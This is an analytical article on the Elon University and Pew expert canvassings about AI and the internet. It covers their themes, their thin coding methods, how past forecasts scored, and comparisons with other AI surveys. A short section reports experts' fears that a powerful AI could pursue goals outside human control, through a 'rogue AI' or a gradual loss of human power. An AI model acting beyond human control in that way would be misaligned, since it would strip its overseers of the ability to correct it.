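The 2025–26 round was about resilience, and Anderson and Rainie report that most essay writers thought individual "grit" would not be enough. Fernando Barrio, a law professor at Queen Mary University of London, argued that AI moves decisions from open human disagreement into opaque technical systems and spreads the responsibility for them. Courage doesn't help much when a person who suffers from a decision may be unable to find out who made it. Rotenberg, writing again, concluded that courts, regulators and ombudspersons must give people ways to contest automated decisions. He also wanted some uses banned, because certain harms are irreversible once a system is entrenched.

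The remedies were more specific than those of 2018 and included independent safety audits before release, labels for AI-generated content, and taxes that discourage companies from replacing workers. Some respondents also wanted deliberate "friction", points at which a system makes its user stop and think. Helen Edwards, co-founder of the Artificiality Institute, applied the idea to schools, where students would struggle with a problem before getting any help from AI.

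Some respondents thought people needed less protection. The technology policy analyst Adam Thierer expected people to meet the challenge as they had before, because of their "remarkable coping capabilities". The writer David Brin proposed that AI systems hold one another accountable, and cited rival lawyers, businesses and scientists as a precedent. His proposal works only if the systems really compete.

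Rainie said in Anderson and Rainie's news release that the emphasis on institutions surprised him, because the organisers had been wondering about individual resilience. The eight dimensions of resilience that respondents considered were mostly personal qualities. But the essay question also asked about "societies" and "human and systems resilience", so respondents were not raising the subject unprompted.

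### The minority who wrote about extinction

In the same news release, Anderson said that the central risk respondents described was a gradual transfer of human agency rather than a single catastrophe. A few essay writers feared much worse. David Krueger, an AI safety researcher at the University of Montreal, objected in the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Essays* that the questions seemed to assume humans would continue to exist. He expected AI to surpass human intelligence in all areas in roughly five years unless something changed, and thought extinction could be more likely than not. He proposed an international ban on developing more powerful systems.

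Mikhail Samin, co-founder of the AI Governance and Safety Institute, wrote that developers know how to make AI more powerful but not how to stop a sufficiently powerful system from pursuing random goals outside human control.

Krueger described a fast route to extinction, through a rogue AI, and a slow one, in which humanity gradually loses power. The slow route starts with the loss of agency that worried most other respondents, though they did not take that concern as far as extinction.

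The essays probably understate how many respondents take existential risk from AI seriously, because many people will agree with a statement that they would not choose to write about. In autumn 2023, 48% of respondents thought it likely that artificial general intelligence could pose an existential risk, but extinction was not among that round's five themes.

### What persisted, grew and faded

Loss of agency has been the most persistent concern. It came first on the list of concerns in 2018, was the subject of the 2022 question, and was the top worry in 2026. Its place in 2018 is unsurprising, since that year's question included the words "autonomy and agency". The 2026 essay question contained neither word, though respondents had just answered a closed question about how far AI would "influence, guide or control" human activity. Job loss and dependence also recur throughout, with dependence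 called complacency in 2026.

Concern about identity, purpose and human relationships grew, as did worry about losing a shared sense of reality. Disinformation was one part of "mayhem" in 2018 and had its own chapter by 2026. Fears of extinction came from "a few" respondents in 2018 and "some" in 2023, and appeared in signed essays in 2026, but without counts this is weak evidence that they grew.

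Weapons, cybercrime and surveillance became less prominent. Individual essays still discussed them in 2026, but none of the eight major issues in that year's summary was mainly about them. Health care was a leading hope in 2018, but the 2026 summary lists medical diagnosis among the areas in which AI could narrow people's free will. Respondents earlier saw better education as a benefit of AI, and later proposed education as a defence against it.

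Changes in the questions could explain much of this. In 2018 the organisers suggested a health care setting and a learning environment as examples to write about, and in the winter of 2022–23 they named health and knowledge among the five areas to discuss. The 2026 essay question mentioned neither. Nothing in the 2018 wording suggested surveillance or weapons, so respondents' concerns about them are better evidence of what was on their minds.

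Some themes also persist because the same people respond in several rounds. The futurist Barry Chudakov appears in the reports on the 2018, 2022, 2024–25 and 2025–26 rounds. Gorbis argued in both 2018 and 2026 that political and regulatory systems mattered more than the technology, which shows one expert's steady opinion rather than two experts reaching the same conclusion.

### How essays become themes

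To count themes, researchers usually write a codebook that defines each one. Two or more people then apply it separately to the same answers and report how well they agree. A common measure is Cohen's kappa, (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ), where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two coders each find job loss in 20% of the essays and agree on 85% of all the essays. Chance would give 68% agreement (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8), so kappa is 0.17/0.32, or about 0.53, which is only moderate.

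The method statements for the rounds of 2018, summer 2022, winter 2022–23, 2024–25 and 2025–26 describe no codebook and no test of agreement between coders. The reports list themes without counts, even for the "most-often mentioned" concerns of 2018, and use words such as "many", "some" and "a number of" instead. Outsiders could count the themes themselves, since the 2018 report links to the complete answers and the Imagining the Digital Future Center displays 194 essays from 2025 in full.

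The lack of counts matters most for the main claim of 2026, that the "vast majority of expert respondents" called for a coordinated resilience infrastructure. None of the published closed questions covered this. Only 249 of the 386 respondents wrote anything, so even if all of them agreed, they would be 65% of respondents. The claim might be true of those who wrote essays. The Imagining the Digital Future Center's summary of the same canvassing, on its page for *Human Purpose in Peril* (2026), has "the majority".

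Page counts don't reliably show how common a view was among respondents, because one long essay can fill as much space as a dozen short ones. In Anderson and Rainie's full report for 2026, the chapters on agency and institutions take up 112 of the 329 pages of essays. Anderson and Rainie also put each essay in a single chapter, under a headline they chose. Extinction has no chapter, and the essays by Krueger and Samin are in the chapter on agency, 27th and 29th of 32. That chapter begins with the long, signed essays and has its two anonymous contributions near the end.

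The ideas chosen for the summaries tend to be striking. The centre's 2025 selection, which it calls a "small, smart sampler", opens with the forecaster Paul Saffo's prediction of a multi-trillion-dollar corporation with no human staff except the executives and board that the law requires. Such predictions may not be typical even of the essays they come from.

### Language models on both sides

In 2026, 26% of essay writers reported using a language model to some degree, up from 18% of those who answered the year before. The share whose use had made a significant difference rose from 2% to 7%, or from about 4 people to about 14. The two groups are not quite comparable, because more people answered in 2025 (223) than wrote essays in 2026.

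In 2025 the authors briefly tried language models for the analysis, found "serious flaws and inaccuracies" and did without them. A year later they used them to help identify broad themes and organise the report. The Imagining the Digital Future Center says on its method page that the models made no substantial contribution but helped to spark the authors' thinking. The page does not name the models or compare their suggestions with themes people found unaided.

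Help from AI doesn't make a respondent's argument worse, but it can make counts of shared views misleading. If ten respondents ask similar models for ideas and get similar suggestions, their essays may agree without being ten independent opinions. A model used to find themes in the essays could then pick out points that other models supplied.

### Range instead of frequency

Defenders of the canvassings can reply that none of this affects their main purpose, which is to collect a diverse range of ideas and doesn't require a codebook. Matias's question about which humans are in control and Krueger's objection to the premise of the 2026 questions would be just as useful if nobody else had raised them.

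This is a good defence of the essays and a reason to read them as a catalogue of arguments. The range of arguments still depends on whom the organisers invite and what they ask, but a reader can add missing ones from elsewhere. The defence does not justify phrases such as "vast majority", which are claims about frequency and need counts.

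## How earlier predictions turned out and how other surveys compare

Several canvassings asked about years that have now passed, so readers can compare the answers with events. The organisers first did this at length in December 2020, when *Predicting the Internet* (Vogels, Rainie and Anderson, 2020) reviewed what respondents had expected of that year.

### The organisers' review of 2020

Vogels and her co-authors write that they "have chosen" eight trends but give no reason for the choice. The trends cover nine of the 33 scenarios for 2020 in the four canvassings they drew on. Two of the three authors had also led those canvassings, so they selected and assessed their own questions.

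| Scenario for 2020 | Asked in | Respondents | Verdict in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The internet has enhanced human intelligence | 2009–10 | 81% agreed | Evidence on both sides |
| Institutions are significantly more efficient and responsive | 2009–10 | 72% agreed | Mixed |
| Anyone anywhere can use mobile communications at extremely low cost | 2005–06 | 56% agreed | Wide coverage, uneven use and prices |
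| Social tolerance has advanced significantly, largely because of the internet | 2007–08 | 56% disagreed | Doubters broadly right |
| English has displaced some languages | 2005–06 | 57% disagreed | Doubters "somewhat accurate" |
| Knowledge workers have willingly merged work and personal time | 2007–08 | 56% agreed | "Indisputably true" |
| Virtual reality makes most people more productive and many addicted | 2005–06 | 56% agreed | Not quite |
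| Augmented reality and virtual worlds are popular | 2007–08 | 55% agreed | Not yet |
| Technology firms must help protect citizens from their governments | 2011 | 51% agreed | Neither this nor the opposite |

Vogels and colleagues concluded that many of the forecasts were "on the mark", which seems generous. The scenario about work described people who had chosen to give up the boundary between work and personal time and were better off for it. The main evidence that it came true was the pandemic, when people had to work from home.

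The mobile scenario was false as worded, though respondents who expected only that mobile networks would reach most of the world were right. Networks of 3G or better covered about 93% of the world, but 3.6 billion people still did not use the internet. A gigabyte of data cost an average of $75.20 in Zimbabwe and $0.88 in the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

The majority's predictions were most accurate on tolerance and languages, where it rejected the scenarios. Rejecting a scenario that makes several claims is safer than accepting it, because one false claim makes the whole scenario false. The tolerance scenario, for example, required declines in violence, sectarian strife and hate crimes. Christine Boese, a digital strategist who had predicted more polarisation online, told the organisers in 2020 that she was still very surprised by how far it had spread into face-to-face life.

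### The internet and intelligence

The 81% for intelligence covers only the 371 experts who had taken part regularly. *The Future of the Internet* (Anderson and Rainie, 2010) also gives 76% for all 895 respondents, which implies that about 72% of the other 524 agreed. The 2020 review gives only the higher figure.

The question came out of a dispute in *The Atlantic*. The writer Nicholas Carr had asked whether Google was making people stupid, and the futurist Jamais Cascio had replied that technology was improving their ability to solve new problems. In 2020 Carr thought that research had supported him. Cascio said he had "entirely missed" the internet's effect on emotion, which he now considered the main story of the decade. He thought the internet seemed to be making people angry, though he wasn't sure it was making them stupid. He explained the oversight by saying that futurists had seen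 the internet as a technology of the mind and had then confused the mind with intelligence.

The closed question could not have picked this up, because both of its options were about intelligence, but at least one written answer did. In 2010, Larry Press of California State University, Dominguez Hills, suspected that changes in emotion and personality would be more marked than changes in intelligence. His answer supports reading the essays, though nobody at the time could have known that it deserved more attention than the hundreds of others.

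### Surveillance and filtering in 2004

*The Future of the Internet* (Fox, Anderson and Rainie, 2005) reports that 59% of respondents to the first canvassing agreed that networked devices in clothes, cars and phones would allow more surveillance and lead to more arrests by 2014. Only 32% agreed that most people would use the internet to filter out political views that conflicted with their own, while 37% disagreed and 13% challenged the prediction. These percentages are of all respondents, including those who skipped the question. Without them, agreement rises to 72% on surveillance and 39% on filtering.

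The surveillance prediction has held up well, since police now routinely use data from phones. The answer on filtering looks wrong, given how much people now blame the internet for political division. But a respondent could expect politics to get worse and still reject either of the statement's claims, that *most* people would filter and that consensus would become "difficult or impossible". In the same questionnaire, 48% agreed that groups of political and religious zealots would grow online.

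### Two forecasts for 2025

Pew Research Center's *AI, Robotics, and the Future of Jobs* covers a 2014 question on whether AI and robots would displace more jobs than they created by 2025. Of 1,896 respondents, 48% said yes and 52% said no. Many of the 48% also feared large increases in inequality and masses of effectively unemployable people.

That darker picture had not come true in the United States by 2025. Employers there had roughly 20 million more people on their payrolls than in early 2014, and unemployment had fallen from above 6% to a little over 4%. But the question was whether AI and robots would have destroyed more jobs than they created, and these figures don't show that. If AI and robots had destroyed three million jobs and created one million while the rest of the economy added 22 million, total employment would have grown by 20 million and the correct answer would still have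 been yes.

Some of the 52% may have been right for the wrong reason. Michael Glassman of Ohio State University wrote that people would be surprised by how limited AI was, which now looks wrong. Others expected new industries to replace lost jobs, an argument that doesn't depend on AI being limited. Public fear about jobs has grown since the target date. Quinnipiac University (2026) found in March that 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce job opportunities, up from 56% in April 2025, though the poll didn't measure employment itself.

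The second forecast dates from summer 2020. Pew Research Center's *Experts Say the ‘New Normal’ in 2025 Will Be Far More Tech-Driven* (2021) reports that 47% of 915 respondents expected changes caused by the pandemic to make life mostly worse for most people in 2025 than it was before the pandemic, and 39% expected them to make it mostly better. The other 14% expected life to be "not much different" from what it would have been without the pandemic. The first two options compare 2025 with early 2020, while the third compares it with a 2025 in which the pandemic never happened. Someone who thought life was improving anyway and that the pandemic would change little could have picked either "better" or "not much different".

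The Gallup World Poll, which asks people to rate their lives from 0 to 10, provides a rough check. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the world average was 5.44 in 2025 and had barely moved in over a decade. By that measure, life was neither clearly better nor clearly worse. A respondent could object that an average reveals little about "most people", or that prices, health or freedom would be a better test. The question's wording allows either objection.

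### Why these answers are hard to score

Some of the 2004 predictions were easy to check. One was that 90% of Americans would have fast internet at home by 2014. 52% of respondents agreed, but the actual figure was about 70%. Another, which 32% agreed with, was that more than half of American votes would be cast online by 2014, and this was wrong. The statement with the most support, at 66%, was that at least one "devastating" attack would hit the country's information networks or power grid within ten years. Whether it came true depends on what counts as devastating.

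A prediction that combines several claims is less likely to come true than it sounds. If a scenario has three independent parts, each with an 80% chance of coming true, the chance of all three is 0.8³, or about 51%, so a respondent who firmly believes each part should be almost undecided about the whole. There is also no agreed way to score the answer when only one part comes true.

Respondents didn't give probabilities either. A standard way to score a probability is the Brier score, (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If AI had not displaced more jobs than it created by 2025, someone who had put the chance at 55% would score 0.30 and someone who had put it at 95% would score 0.90, but both would have answered yes in the canvassing. The share of respondents who agree is not a probability, and neither was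 the 63% in 2018.

Anderson and Rainie report that 61% said they expected the internet to stay as open as its founders had intended, but many of them described their answer as a "hope" and not necessarily what they expected. The organisers had warned respondents that they would struggle with most of the choices, and wanted the difficulty to inspire longer explanations. This approach makes sense for collecting arguments, but it makes the percentages a poor basis for a track record.

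A forecast also needs a rule, set in advance, for deciding whether the predicted event has happened. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), for example, forecasters estimated when the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. On 12 June 2026, shortly after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The institute did not count this because the models had already been released. The rule lets readers see why the institute made that decision, even though some will find it pedantic.

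### Who the other surveys ask

Elon has put its own questions to the public. For the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Methodology and topline findings* (2025), the polling company SSRS surveyed 1,005 American adults from a panel it recruits mainly by randomly selecting home addresses. The margin of error is 3.5 percentage points.

Pew Research Center surveyed the public and AI experts separately in 2024 for *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*. According to the report's methodology, Pew listed everyone based in the United States who had presented or published at any of 21 AI conferences in 2023 and 2024, and found email addresses for 7,933 people. Very few people replied to the first invitations, so Pew waited for the academic year to start and offered a $25 gift card. About 13%, or 1,013 people, took part.

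AI Impacts, a research group, surveys people who have published at leading AI conferences. Its autumn 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents, about 15% of those it contacted.

The Forecasting Research Institute leads the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which asks the same people for forecasts every month. The panel includes AI experts, members of the public, and superforecasters, who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the eighth round.

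| Survey | Respondents | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagining the Digital Future Center, July 2025 | US adults | How will AI change being human by 2035? | 9% better, 25% worse, 41% both equally |
| Pew Research Center, August–October 2024 | AI experts and 5,410 US adults | What impact will AI have on the US over 20 years? | Positive: 56% of experts, 17% of the public |
| AI Impacts, autumn 2023 | Published AI researchers | When will machines outperform people at every task? | Even chance by 2047 |
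| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | AI experts, superforecasters and the public | What impact will AI have on the US over 20 years? | Positive: 57.5% of experts, 69.8% of superforecasters, 42.0% of the public |

All of these depend on people choosing to reply. After refusals and dropouts at every stage, only 3% of the people Pew tried to recruit answered its public survey, a response rate no higher than the lowest among the canvassings. But Pew selected those people at random and could weight the answers to match the population. It had no population totals for AI experts, so it left their answers unweighted and noted that they represent only those who responded. It still published a margin of error of 3.1 points for the experts, which is hard to justify because it invited everyone on its list instead of drawing a random sample.

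### Where the results agree and clash

The Elon poll offers the most direct comparison, because the public answered the same questions about six months after the experts did. One in five members of the public did not know how AI would change being human, compared with one in twenty experts. Among the rest, 51% of the public and 53% of the experts expected changes for better and worse in equal measure.

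The two groups differed more on particular traits. Only 17% of the public expected AI to do more good than harm to creativity, compared with 39% in the canvassing. For decision-making and problem-solving, the shares were 16% and 40%. Imagining the Digital Future Center (2025) lists individual agency among the areas where the groups were similarly concerned. The shares giving negative answers were close (49% and 44%), but only 11% of the public expected mostly positive change, compared with 29% of the canvassing's respondents.

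Since the wording was identical, these gaps probably come from who answered, though the centre points out that AI also changed during those six months. Education is unlikely to explain the gaps, because members of the public with more formal education were more likely to expect harm, while the canvassing's highly educated respondents were more hopeful than the public about these traits.

Pew's experts were much more positive about AI than the canvassings' respondents. In that study, 47% of the AI experts were more excited than concerned about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 15% were more concerned than excited. In the canvassings of 2022–23 and autumn 2023, 37% were more concerned and at most 18% were more excited. The questions covered different subjects, but the size of the gap suggests that the choice of experts strongly affects the results. People who present papers on AI have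 mostly chosen to build or study it, while the canvassings also attract many of its critics.

Results also depend on who is sampled to represent the public. Pew Research Center (2025) found that only 17% of Americans expected AI to have a positive impact over 20 years, compared with 42% of the Forecasting Research Institute's public panel. That panel consists largely of especially engaged participants in earlier research. Weighting can make it resemble the country in age or education, but cannot remove an unusual interest in forecasting. The institute's survey was later, but that probably doesn't explain its higher figure, because Americans became more worried about jobs in the meantime.

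The surveys agree most closely on which abilities are at risk. In the institute's panel, 72.7% of experts expected AI to make people better at solving problems, but 68.4% expected it to make them worse at forming meaningful relationships, as did two-thirds of its public group. Project Liberty Institute's *People Aren’t Convinced AI Will Make Us Better Humans* describes a similar pattern among Americans. Majorities were negative about relationships and creative thinking, while views on problem-solving and decisions were more balanced. The canvassing's respondents were also more pessimistic about social and emotional intelligence than about problem-solving. This agreement makes the ranking more credible than any single percentage, but it isn't evidence that the predictions will come true.

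### When the question makes the difference

The surveys of AI researchers show how much wording can affect forecasts. AI Impacts' respondents gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but that every occupation would be fully automated only by 2116. A machine that could do every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every job, so most of the 69-year gap must come from whether the question asks about tasks or occupations. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists framing effects among the main limits of expert surveys, along with selection bias and anchoring, in which a number that respondents have just seen influences their answers.

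The phrase "better off" in the 2018 canvassing is just as sensitive. The Forecasting Research Institute asked for separate forecasts of health, wealth and life satisfaction. If AI progresses rapidly, the median expert expects American life expectancy to reach 95 by 2100, ten years more than with slow progress, and growth in rich countries to reach 5% a year by 2050, up from about 2%. But the median forecasts of life satisfaction barely move, mostly rising to about 5.5 or 5.6 out of 10 by 2040, however fast AI advances. Someone who holds all these views could answer yes or no when asked whether AI will leave most people better off, depending on whether they judge by health and wealth or by life satisfaction.

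Questions about risk have the same problem. In autumn 2023, nearly half of the canvassing's respondents thought it likely that artificial general intelligence "could pose" an existential risk. The Forecasting Research Institute instead asked experts how likely an AI-related catastrophe was to kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 10% if AI progresses rapidly by 2030 and 2% if it progresses slowly. Someone who puts the chance at 10% could also agree that AI "could pose" an existential risk, so these results do not conflict.

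Pessimism about the future may not have much to do with AI either. In the Atlantic Council's *Welcome to 2036*, 63% of 447 respondents to a survey in late 2025 expected the world to be worse off in ten years, and 37% expected it to be better off. The 2018 canvassing had the same split in reverse, but the Atlantic Council asked about the world as a whole.

### What a forecasting panel adds

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel keeps the same members, so it can measure changes of mind, which no pair of canvassings can do. In 2025 and again in 2026, the institute asked members how AI's impact by 2040 would compare with that of earlier technologies on a ten-point scale, where electricity is at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the averages rose modestly, from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters.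 The institute reports that 74% of participants stayed within one point of their first answer.

Scoring also reveals mistakes early. In the same round, the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would be able to complete software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours, with 80% success. Before the survey closed, the testing organisation METR put a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours on this measure, so the forecast was almost certainly too low.

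Other forecasters have done better on some questions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares median forecasts with results on several AI tests. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the median forecast for the top score was 40% and the actual top score was 40.7%. On Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skills, the median forecast was 20 points too low. People who predict test scores well may not be able to foresee how AI will affect identity or trust, which are major subjects of the canvassings. Scoreable questions about those subjects are harder to write, although the life-satisfaction forecasts show that it is sometimes possible.
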